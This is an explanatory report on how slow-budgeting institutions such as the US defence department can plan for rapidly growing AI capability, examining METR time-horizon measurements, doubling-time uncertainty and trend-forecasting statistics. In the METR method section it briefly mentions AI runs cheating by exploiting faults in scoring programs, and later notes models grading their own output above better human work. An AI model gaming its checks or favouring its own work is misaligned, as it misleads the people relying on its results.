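# How slow institutions can plan when AI capability doubles every few months

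## Why slow budgets and fast growth are hard to fit together

Governments, universities, utilities and other large organisations commit much of their money and staff years before they see results. They have to establish a need, get funding approved, and hire people or sign a contract before anyone can build or install anything. Artificial intelligence (AI) has been changing faster than that. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reported that the length of task the best systems can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. An AI system ordered today may therefore be long outdated when it is delivered. An institution may also spend money preparing for advances that never come, because growth slows down or happens in kinds of work that the institution does not do.

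An institution's exposure to rapid AI progress depends largely on two spans of time. The *lead time* runs from when the institution decides on something to when it is in use. The *lock-in period* is how long the institution cannot change a contract, budget or asset without large cost. Because the two add up, a ministry with a three-year lead time and a five-year contract that starts on delivery will still be relying in year eight on a choice it made using evidence from year zero.

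### One purchase through the US defence budget

The budget system of the US Department of Defense is large, slow and unusually well documented. Robert McNamara introduced it in 1961 when he was Secretary of Defense, and it is now called Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE). Every year it produces the department's part of the President's budget request and an updated five-year spending plan. Congress created the Commission on PPBE Reform to examine the system, partly out of concern that the armed forces were adopting new technology too slowly. After more than 400 interviews, the commission described how the system works (Commission on PPBE Reform, 2024).

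Suppose an Air Force command wants an unmanned aircraft that can recognise vehicles in its own camera images, and raises the idea in early 2019. Planning for the fiscal year 2022 budget began then, according to *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* (McGarry, 2022), a Congressional Research Service study. Fiscal year 2022 started on 1 October 2021. On the standard calendar, the idea would proceed as follows.

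| Stage | What happens | Time in a normal year | Dates for the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Policy officials turn national strategy into guidance for the armed services | Guidance due each February | Early 2019 to February 2020 |
| Programming | The Air Force drafts a five-year plan and a central office reviews it | At least a year of drafting, submission in summer, review into autumn | Mid-2019 to autumn 2020 |
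| Budgeting | Budget staff and the White House turn the plan's first year into a request | September to December; request due on the first Monday in February | September 2020 to February 2021 |
| Congress | Committees hold hearings, amend the request and pass spending laws | About eight months | February to October 2021 |
| Execution | The Air Force signs contracts and spends | One to five years to commit the money, depending on its type | From October 2021 |
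| Development | A contractor builds and tests the aircraft | Five years intended on the fast route; over 12 years on average for major programmes | 2026 on the fast route, 2033 or later at the average pace |

These dates assume that nothing goes wrong. The planning guidance should come first, but it came out after its February deadline in seven of the ten years from 2014 to 2023, so the services often began drafting from the previous year's version or an unsigned text. Congress often passes its spending laws late as well. The government then runs on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally forbids new projects, so the aircraft has to wait. The Commission put the usual disruption at about a quarter of the fiscal year, sometimes longer.

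Even without such delays, about two and a half years pass between an idea and its first funding. In the slide deck *Defense Resourcing for the Future*, Sayer (2024), the Commission's executive director, drew a timeline from "I have an idea!" to "I can finally execute my idea" and noted that anything new in fiscal year 2025 needed an idea from 2023 or earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) likewise gives more than two years as typical. The Commission heard that getting an issue through the process, including the contract, often takes two years and sometimes four or more.

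Getting the money is also only the first step in building something. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed 104 of the department's costliest weapon programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). It found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to over 12 years. An off-the-shelf product could be in use much sooner, but a new aircraft on the fast route would take about seven and a half years from first planning to service, if the programme kept to its schedule.

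The department can sometimes avoid waiting for the next budget cycle. Senior leaders can change a budget late in its preparation if they care enough and everyone agrees. Officials can also move money that Congress has already granted, which is called reprogramming. Sayer estimated that this takes about three months or longer, compared with two years or more for a new budget cycle. But the sums are limited, and larger transfers need the consent of all the congressional defence committees.

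Officials also learn slowly, because budget cycles overlap. McGarry writes that in June 2022 officials were spending the 2022 budget, following the 2023 budget through Congress, drafting the 2024 budget and planning the one for 2025. They had to plan 2025 before they knew how 2022 had turned out. The Commission concedes in its report that it is hard to predict what technology will be available in three to six months, "let alone two to four years in advance".

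Not all of this delay is waste. The Commission credited the process with making officials look at costs over several years, giving many parties a hearing and supplying Congress with what it needs for oversight. Some of the people it interviewed blamed the slowness on vague early planning rather than on the later stages. The Commission nevertheless recommended replacing the system, and the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, is still working on reform, according to its *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* page.

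Other governments fix their budgets for longer. A UK spending review typically sets departments' budgets for three or four years. The European Union's long-term budget sets spending ceilings for seven years, so its members agreed the ceilings for 2027 in 2020.

### How growth adds up over a lead time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. Its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. The best-known example is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors chip makers fit onto a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore published the first version in 1965 and settled on the two-year pace in 1975. Moore's law is a trend observed in the industry rather than a law of physics, so it isn't guaranteed to continue.

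If a quantity keeps a constant doubling time *d*, then over a lead time *L* it grows by the factor

2^(*L*/*d*)

where *L*/*d* is simply the number of doublings that fit into the lead time. With a lead time of 36 months and a doubling time of 12 months there are three doublings, and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Thirty-six months is about what the Air Force would need to get from first planning to a signed contract if Congress ran a few months late.

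| Lead time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months (Moore's law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 24 months | 100-fold | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 36 months | 1,000-fold | 35-fold | 8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 60 months | 100,000-fold | 380-fold | 32-fold | 5.7-fold |

METR's long-run figure for the doubling time is seven months, and 3.6 months represents a pace about twice as fast. Over 36 months, two analysts who used these seemingly close figures would differ by a factor of 29 in their forecasts of AI capability on the day of delivery.

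These growth factors are easier to understand as hours of work. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra recalls that in January 2026 the leading model on METR's tests could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human engineer about five hours (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Eight-fold growth from there means tasks of 40 hours, or one working week, and 35-fold growth means about a month's work. Growth of 1,000-fold means 5,000 hours, or roughly two and a half years of one person's work. A manager would buy different systems and hire different people in each case.

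Small errors in the assumed doubling time also matter. If the true doubling time is 10% shorter than assumed, growth over 36 months will be about a quarter more than expected for a planner who assumed 12 months, about half as much again for one who assumed 7 months, and more than double for one who assumed 3.6 months. The faster the growth, the more precisely a planner needs to know its rate, but that precision is getting harder to achieve. The METR update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

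The formula rests on the strong assumption that the doubling time stays the same. Over the 12 years of an average major weapon programme, doubling every 3.6 months would mean growth of about a trillion-fold, which no sensible planner would put in a budget. Planners should expect a *trend break*, a lasting change in the growth rate, at some point, but they can't use the formula to predict when it will come or in which direction. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has drawn up scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to faster progress. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) reports that the OECD judged that present evidence could rule out none of them.

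The planner can also shorten the lead time. Halving it reduces the growth factor to its square root, and does the same to any disagreement about that factor. Over 18 months instead of 36, the two analysts differ by a factor of about five rather than 29. Over the three months of a quick reprogramming, they hardly differ at all, so an institution that can act that fast has much less need of a forecast.

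### Two ways to get it wrong

*Over-extrapolation* means planning for more growth than occurs, or for growth that does not carry over to the institution's own work. *Under-extrapolation* means planning for too little growth. A tax agency that answers letters from the public and needs three years to introduce any new system could make either mistake.

In the first case, the agency sees AI improving quickly and expects software to handle most of its letters by the time the new system is ready. It stops replacing clerks who leave and gives up one of its offices. Three years later, AI systems have become far better at writing code, but they still mishandle letters with missing attachments and contradictory dates. The backlog grows, and the agency has to recruit and train clerks again.

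In the second case, the agency assumes that software will stay about as good as it is today. It orders a system that sorts letters into piles for clerks to answer, and signs a five-year service contract. By the time the system is delivered, ordinary commercial products can draft sound replies to most of the letters. The agency keeps paying for both the sorting system and the clerks until the contract ends.

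The first mistake has a parallel in US defence purchasing, though the technologies there are of many kinds. GAO found that between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the five-year fast route with technologies that were not yet mature. Their managers were in effect betting that the technology would be ready in time. Of the eight programmes on the route at the time of the review, seven still had immature technologies. In a separate report of June 2026, GAO said that the Army had made three efforts over eight years to acquire augmented-reality headgear for close combat, and soldiers still had no operational system. These plans depended on progress that had not yet happened, though neither finding shows that anyone had relied on a growth curve.

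Cotra's record illustrates the second mistake. In January 2026 the long-run trend implied that the best model would manage tasks of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that growth had sped up and forecast 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a new model at about 12 hours, more than double the previous best, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too low. One measurement is weak evidence, particularly with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, Cotra is a specialist who had already adjusted the trend upwards, while an institution that writes today's capability into a multi-year contract allows for no growth at all.

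### Capability, cost and other people's use

A plan can contain both errors at once, because "AI progress" covers several things that can change at different rates. An institution may be planning for what AI can do, what it costs, or how other people will use it.

Measures such as METR's track performance on software tasks, which is only indirect evidence of whether a system can settle the tax agency's letters correctly. Xavier, summarising research on digital government, warns against treating a high test score as proof that a system will be reliable inside an institution. The benefits also depend on changes the institution must make to its routines, staffing and data, so capability can double several times before the agency's output changes.

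The cost of AI systems changes separately from their capability. Moore's law, strictly speaking, is about the number of transistors, so a buyer who wants to know next year's price of computing needs a separate estimate. A system may be able to answer every letter an agency receives but still cost more per letter than a clerk, in which case the agency should wait. Another system may gain no new abilities for two years while its price falls enough to make it worth buying, and an agency considering it should have a contract ready to sign. Looking only at capability would suggest the opposite decision in each case.

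The third forecast concerns *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use, which lags behind capability. The institution's own purchases may hardly matter here, because other people's use of AI can affect it too. The Commission on PPBE Reform argued for faster budgeting largely because commercial firms now lead in technologies such as AI and because rival powers were putting them to military use. Similarly, if taxpayers start using AI to write objections and appeals, the agency will receive more and longer ones, whether or not it has bought an AI system itself.

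## What the measurements of AI capability show

To plan for what AI will be able to do on the day of delivery, a planner needs a *capability metric*, a number that tracks what AI systems can do. The best known is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. Cotra's figures of five and twelve hours were time horizons.

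A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take people. It does not mean that a system can work alone for two hours, though the name can be misread that way. AI systems usually finish the tasks they get right several times faster than people do.

### How METR computes a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's method in detail. The first step is to find how long each task takes people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), so a single slow attempt counts for less than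 it would in an ordinary average. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates instead.

METR then gives each AI model a set of tools, runs it six times on each of the same tasks and scores the results automatically. Human reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a fault in the scoring program. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model, and METR does not test every model. By the summer of 2026, for example, it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

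In the third step METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results. The curve relates the length of a task to the chance that the model completes it. In its simplest form it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and *b* = 1. It would then complete a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. The same curve crosses 80% at 30 minutes, which is the model's 80% horizon.

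With these invented values, the curve would reach 99% only for tasks of about 73 seconds or less. Real models have curves of different steepness, but the example shows why METR publishes no 99% horizon, which would take a great many very short tasks to measure. An agency that can tolerate only one wrong letter in a hundred therefore can't get the horizon it needs from either published figure.

The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first tested it. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An office whose work resembles the tasks GPT-5 always failed gains nothing by running it again.

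METR takes the models that led the field when they came out, plots the logarithm of each one's horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line to the points. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling adds one, so the slope is the number of doublings per year. Two points are enough for a rough check. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's revised tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. The horizon grew 91-fold, which is six and a half doublings in 32 months, or one about every five months. METR's line, which also uses the models in between, gives a doubling time of a little over four months.

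METR also fitted other curves to its March 2025 data. Exponential growth fitted much better than linear growth or growth that reaches infinity at a set date. METR did not favour a curve that levels off, because the data showed no slowing from which to estimate the ceiling. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, and tiny changes in the data could move the estimated ceiling almost anywhere. A good exponential fit is therefore not evidence that growth will continue.

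### Why the published doubling times differ

METR's seven-month figure dates from March 2025. In January 2026, METR published new estimates from a larger set of tasks. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table gives the results in days, with confidence intervals in brackets where METR gave them. The last column applies the new rate to a 36-month lead time.

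| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth over 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 48-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 330-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 5,300-fold |

The 196.5-day figure, which METR rounds to seven months, relies on old estimates for three early models that METR did not retest. The 108.9 days in the bottom row equal 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, adds to the confusion by giving four months as the pace on METR's original chart. That is close to the figure for models since 2023 but far from the figure for the whole record.

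Later starting dates give shorter doubling times on both sets of tasks, which suggests that growth has sped up. But the evidence is thinnest for the most recent period, for which METR gave no confidence interval. A planner who uses the bottom row instead of the top one expects about a hundred times more growth over 36 months.

Changing the tasks also made progress since 2023 look about 20% faster, although the models were the same. The estimates fell for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and rose for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better overall, but thinks its mix of difficulty is slightly different, so it measures a slightly different trend. Anyone comparing doubling times from different years should first check that they cover the same period and tasks.

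METR's method treats every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans as an equal step in difficulty for AI. The statistician William Fithian tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) by re-estimating the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

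If anything, this makes the recent record more impressive. If models had improved steadily, their horizons would have grown quickly through the easy stretch and more slowly after it. By METR's figures, the leading models had passed that stretch by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a horizon of an hour, and their horizons went on doubling at least as fast. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes the objection further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say whether capability itself grows exponentially. An institution can accept this limit if it only wants to know when a system will manage a particular kind of task, but the limit matters much more to someone who wants to describe AI progress in general.

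### Where the tests run out

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026 it was running out of such tasks, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged set nearly saturated. When a model solves almost every task, its 50% point lies beyond the longest ones, and the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

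METR is also least certain about the length of the long tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of just over five hours had a confidence interval of about 3 to 12 hours, which was still narrower than the interval from the old task set. With so few tasks, one or two results can shift a score. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique written when the old task set was in use, counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for leading models. It also said that a developer could raise its model's score by training on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems.

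On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, were unreliable with its current tasks. Planners who quote horizons of a week or a month from this period are therefore relying on extrapolation.

METR responded with harder tests in November 2026. The update by Kinniment and colleagues includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, so the warning from May is not evidence that progress had stopped at 16 hours. But the longer record now combines results from different sets of tasks, and the change in January 2026 showed how much a new set can alter the measured pace.

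*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) finds that the doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons themselves to uncertainty about how long tasks take people. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may come from a few attempts or an expert's guess, and it leaves out failed attempts. When the reanalysis carried these uncertainties through to the final results, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

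If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every point on the chart moves up or down by the same distance and the slope of the line stays the same. For planning, such an error shifts the date at which a system reaches a given horizon. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling the system would get there about five months earlier or later than expected. That is tolerable with a lead time of three years. A 10% error in the doubling time is more serious because it compounds.

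ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish faster. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, the estimated horizons of recent models are too low, and the true growth is faster than METR's estimate.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

All of these estimates describe models that METR has tested, mostly after their release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data from Anthropic, which develops Claude. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

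The published case rests largely on an index of benchmark results, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examines in detail in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3-fold to 3-fold. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold. One could still argue from public models alone that Anthropic had made a single large jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept its old pace.

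The difference between a jump and a faster pace matters for long plans because only a faster pace keeps widening the gap with the earlier trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a mixture of the two also fits quite well, with a jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts protected information that could speed up other AI developers. METR stated where redactions affected its conclusions and was free to publish its highest-level findings. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, but the analysis behind that finding is redacted.

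The assessment is a good reason for planners to include a faster case among the possibilities, with 1.3-fold and 3-fold acceleration both still open. It does not justify dividing METR's doubling time by 1.9 and planning for a doubling every ten weeks. That calculation assumes that one point on the index always corresponds to the same number of doublings in task length, which nobody has shown, and it applies one company's figure to the whole industry.

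### How far test tasks resemble office work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Most jobs are messier. In earlier studies, METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result rather than a program checking it. METR also bases its estimates of how long tasks take humans on people who don't know the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. A clerk who has handled a taxpayer's file for years might need far less time.

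The November update included tests of work that calls for judgment. In one, models had to design new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. In another test, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish, so there may be no reliable doubling time for it in the near future.

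Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, which had six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded them by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65% on average.

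The second round, in November, tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models reached the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a hired contractor at analysing a data centre.

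Eleven tasks at a small research organisation are weak evidence about how AI would perform at a tax agency or a hospital. The models did not meet the standard anywhere, which is a reason not to cut staff yet. But Anthropic's leading model rose from 65% to 82% between two rounds whose reports were published three weeks apart. If Epoch graded both rounds in the same way, an institution that assumed the October result would hold for the next three years would be expecting too little progress.

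In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) draws a much more sceptical conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He compares the companies' internal horizons at 80% success with the horizons implied by the METR trend. For the same models, the implied horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons were therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

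Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than expected from the trend. Newsroom America confirms the general direction, reporting that OpenAI found its models do less well on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. People disagree about how to interpret the difference.

One of the three objections Naam takes up is that the comparison relies on the wrong measure. The 26.7-hour figure comes from converting scores on Epoch's index into horizons, not from METR's own measurements, which became unreliable at 16 hours. This casts more doubt on the exact ratios than on the conclusion. If the conversion were five times too high, OpenAI's internal horizon would still be about 27 times shorter than the trend implies.

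Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, explaining that the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The critique therefore can't show how Claude performs on Anthropic's own work, but it remains relevant to any institution that buys from OpenAI or Google.

The remaining objection is that some tasks are impossible, and its strength depends on how many. Suppose no system could complete 15% of the jobs employees hand to an AI system, perhaps because a file is missing. To reach 80% overall, the system must then succeed on 94% of the others, which it may manage only when the jobs are very short. If more than 20% of the jobs are impossible, the system has no 80% horizon. This effect could explain some of Naam's gap.

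But a fixed share of impossible jobs shortens the horizon by a fixed factor, as long as the steepness of the curve stays the same, so it can't explain why the gap widened between June and October. A change in the mix of jobs could explain it, since employees may hand over harder work as the models improve. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, so Naam's evidence for a gap is stronger than the evidence that the gap keeps growing.

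### Using the curve in a plan

METR's chart shows that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled roughly every three to seven months, depending on the period and the tasks, for self-contained tasks that a computer can check. This pace held up best of METR's results under reanalysis. The lengths in hours are less dependable and are a poor guide to other occupations. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, starting from different levels, and expects the length of tasks AI can complete to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

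If AI's time horizon on an institution's own tasks is shorter than on METR's but doubles at the same rate, it trails by a constant delay that a plan can allow for. A horizon 33 times shorter is about five doublings behind, which is about 22 months at 131 days per doubling and almost three years at 196.5 days. If the horizon on the institution's tasks grows more slowly, as Naam's figures suggest for OpenAI, the delay keeps growing and no fixed allowance will be right for long. An institution has to test AI on its own work more than once to find out which case applies.

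An institution can't easily tell from a description of the work whether AI can do it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tries to explain which of METR's tasks are hard for AI. The author had GPT-5.4 grade the tasks on various properties, compared the grades with AI performance, and became more inclined to think that simple, measurable properties don't describe the pattern well. A checklist that used such properties to pick tasks "suitable for AI" would have the same weakness.

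Results also depend on which tasks are tested. In a randomised trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 slowed down experienced software developers. A follow-up suggested that newer tools speed them up, but METR now considers that kind of trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Many had also begun to run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to time a single task. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the raw data showed.

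The tax agency could avoid much of this by drawing closed letters at random from its files, including those with missing attachments, before staff know which letters are in the test. Experienced clerks should mark the drafts without knowing whether a colleague or a machine wrote them. Having an AI model mark them would be cheaper, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The sample also has to be large enough to show the reliability the agency needs. To be 95% confident that a system makes mistakes in fewer than one letter in a hundred, the agency would need about 300 letters without an error.

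## Statistical studies of how well growth trends predict

Testing AI on the tax agency's own letters shows the agency what AI can do now. To plan for delivery in three years, the agency also needs to know how far growth usually departs from its trend over that time. The best statistical evidence comes from the falling costs of older technologies, whose records are long enough to compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. AI forecasts have a much shorter record, with large errors in both directions.

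### Farmer and Lafond's model

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. Milk production became about 2% cheaper each year, transistors almost 40% and DNA sequencing 57%. They described each cost as a *random walk with drift*:

log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) + *μ* + *n*

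The drift *μ* is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, so it is negative when the cost falls. The shock *n* is each year's random departure from the drift, with a typical size (standard deviation) of *K*. Logarithms turn a constant percentage change into equal steps.

Forecasting with a random walk with drift differs from fitting a straight line to the data, as METR does. A forecaster using a fitted line expects the cost to return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, each year starts where the last one ended, so a bad year shifts all later ones. The forecast therefore starts from the latest observation and adds the drift, and its errors accumulate.

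The difference affects how a planner should read METR's confidence intervals. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which would mean growth of between 110-fold and 1,200-fold over 36 months. But that interval only reflects uncertainty about the past growth rate. A range for future growth also has to allow for future shocks.

To test their model, Farmer and Lafond used *hindcasting*, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift and the shocks from the previous five yearly changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead and checked the result. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. If the shocks are independent and *K* is known, the model implies

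expected squared error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term, *τ*, comes from future shocks, which add up over time however much past data the forecaster has. The second, *τ*²/*m*, comes from misjudging the drift. That mistake repeats every year, so it grows faster, but a longer record makes it smaller. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record reaches back.

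The table gives the square root of the bracket, which is the typical error in multiples of *K*.

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 16 yearly changes | 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

For a forecast three years ahead, 28 extra years of data reduce the error only from 2.2 to 1.8 times *K*, and even an endless record would leave it at 1.7 times *K*. A planner who has to estimate *K* from the same record must also multiply the squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This doubles the squared error for a record of five yearly changes (*m* = 5) and gives no finite answer for three or fewer.

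The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. To correct for this, Farmer and Lafond allowed for *autocorrelation* by adding to each year's shock a fraction *θ* of the previous year's. A bad year then tends to be followed by another fairly bad one, so good and bad years cancel out less. With *θ* = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. But when they estimated *θ* directly from the individual technologies, the weighted average was only 0.25. The higher value may therefore be compensating for things the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift.

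Progress tended to be slower than forecast more than 11 years ahead, though few records were long enough to test this. Longer records gave better forecasts, as expected if the drift is steady, which is a reason to keep old data even when recent progress looks faster. Farmer and Lafond did not model lasting trend breaks. Several occurred in their data and added to the errors, but they judged that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

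For solar panels, with 33 yearly changes and prices falling about 10% a year, the method gave a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013. That estimate is useful to a utility, but it comes from a sample that favors technologies whose costs fell. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies without a significant fall in cost, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. Someone planning early in a technology's life can't know whether its costs will fall significantly.

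### An illustration with AI time horizons

The same method can use the short record of AI time horizons to estimate a range for three years ahead. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast, and starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, with growth measured in doublings.

The time horizon METR measures has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, or 1.86 times a year. At that rate it would double 5.6 times in three years, growing 48-fold, and the central forecast for November 2028 is about 250 hours, or six working weeks.

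The size of the shocks is harder to estimate, because the record contains only about six yearly changes. It could be estimated from the other technologies instead. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and the curve they fitted gives shocks of about 0.9 doublings a year for a technology improving at AI's speed.

With *τ* = 3 and *m* = 6, the bracket in the formula is 3 + 9/6 = 4.5, and its square root is 2.1. Autocorrelation of 0.63 raises this to 2.6. The typical error is 2.6 × 0.9, or about 2.4 doublings. An 80% range extends 1.28 typical errors to each side, so it runs from 2.5 to 8.6 doublings. That means growth of 6-fold to 390-fold and a horizon of 31 to 2,100 hours, which is from less than a working week to about a year of one person's work.

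The assumed size of the shocks makes a large difference. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The standard deviation of those three growth rates is about 0.5 doublings a year, which is probably an underestimate of the shock size because the first rate is an average over several years. Farmer and Lafond's straight-line fit between the speed of improvement and the size of shocks gives a shock size of 1.4 doublings a year.

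| Assumed yearly shock | Source | 80% range of growth | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 doublings | Spread of Greenblatt's three rates | 15-fold to 150-fold | 79 to 820 hours |
| 0.9 doublings | Farmer and Lafond's curve | 6-fold to 390-fold | 31 to 2,100 hours |
| 1.4 doublings | Farmer and Lafond's straight line | 1.8-fold to 1,300-fold | 9.5 to 6,800 hours |

Even the narrowest range in the table spans a factor of ten, so no row gives much support to a plan for late 2028 that works only at 250 hours.

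Several of the assumptions may not hold. Costs are measured in dollars, but AI capability has no unit of fixed size, an objection that *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises against benchmark data. Farmer and Lafond admit that cost data have a milder form of the same problem, since a television today is a much better product than one from decades ago. AI horizons are also growing faster than anything in their sample, in which the fastest case, DNA sequencing, took about ten months to halve in cost. Both estimates borrowed from their data therefore extrapolate beyond the range they observed. The calculation also treats the starting point as exact, despite its wide confidence interval.

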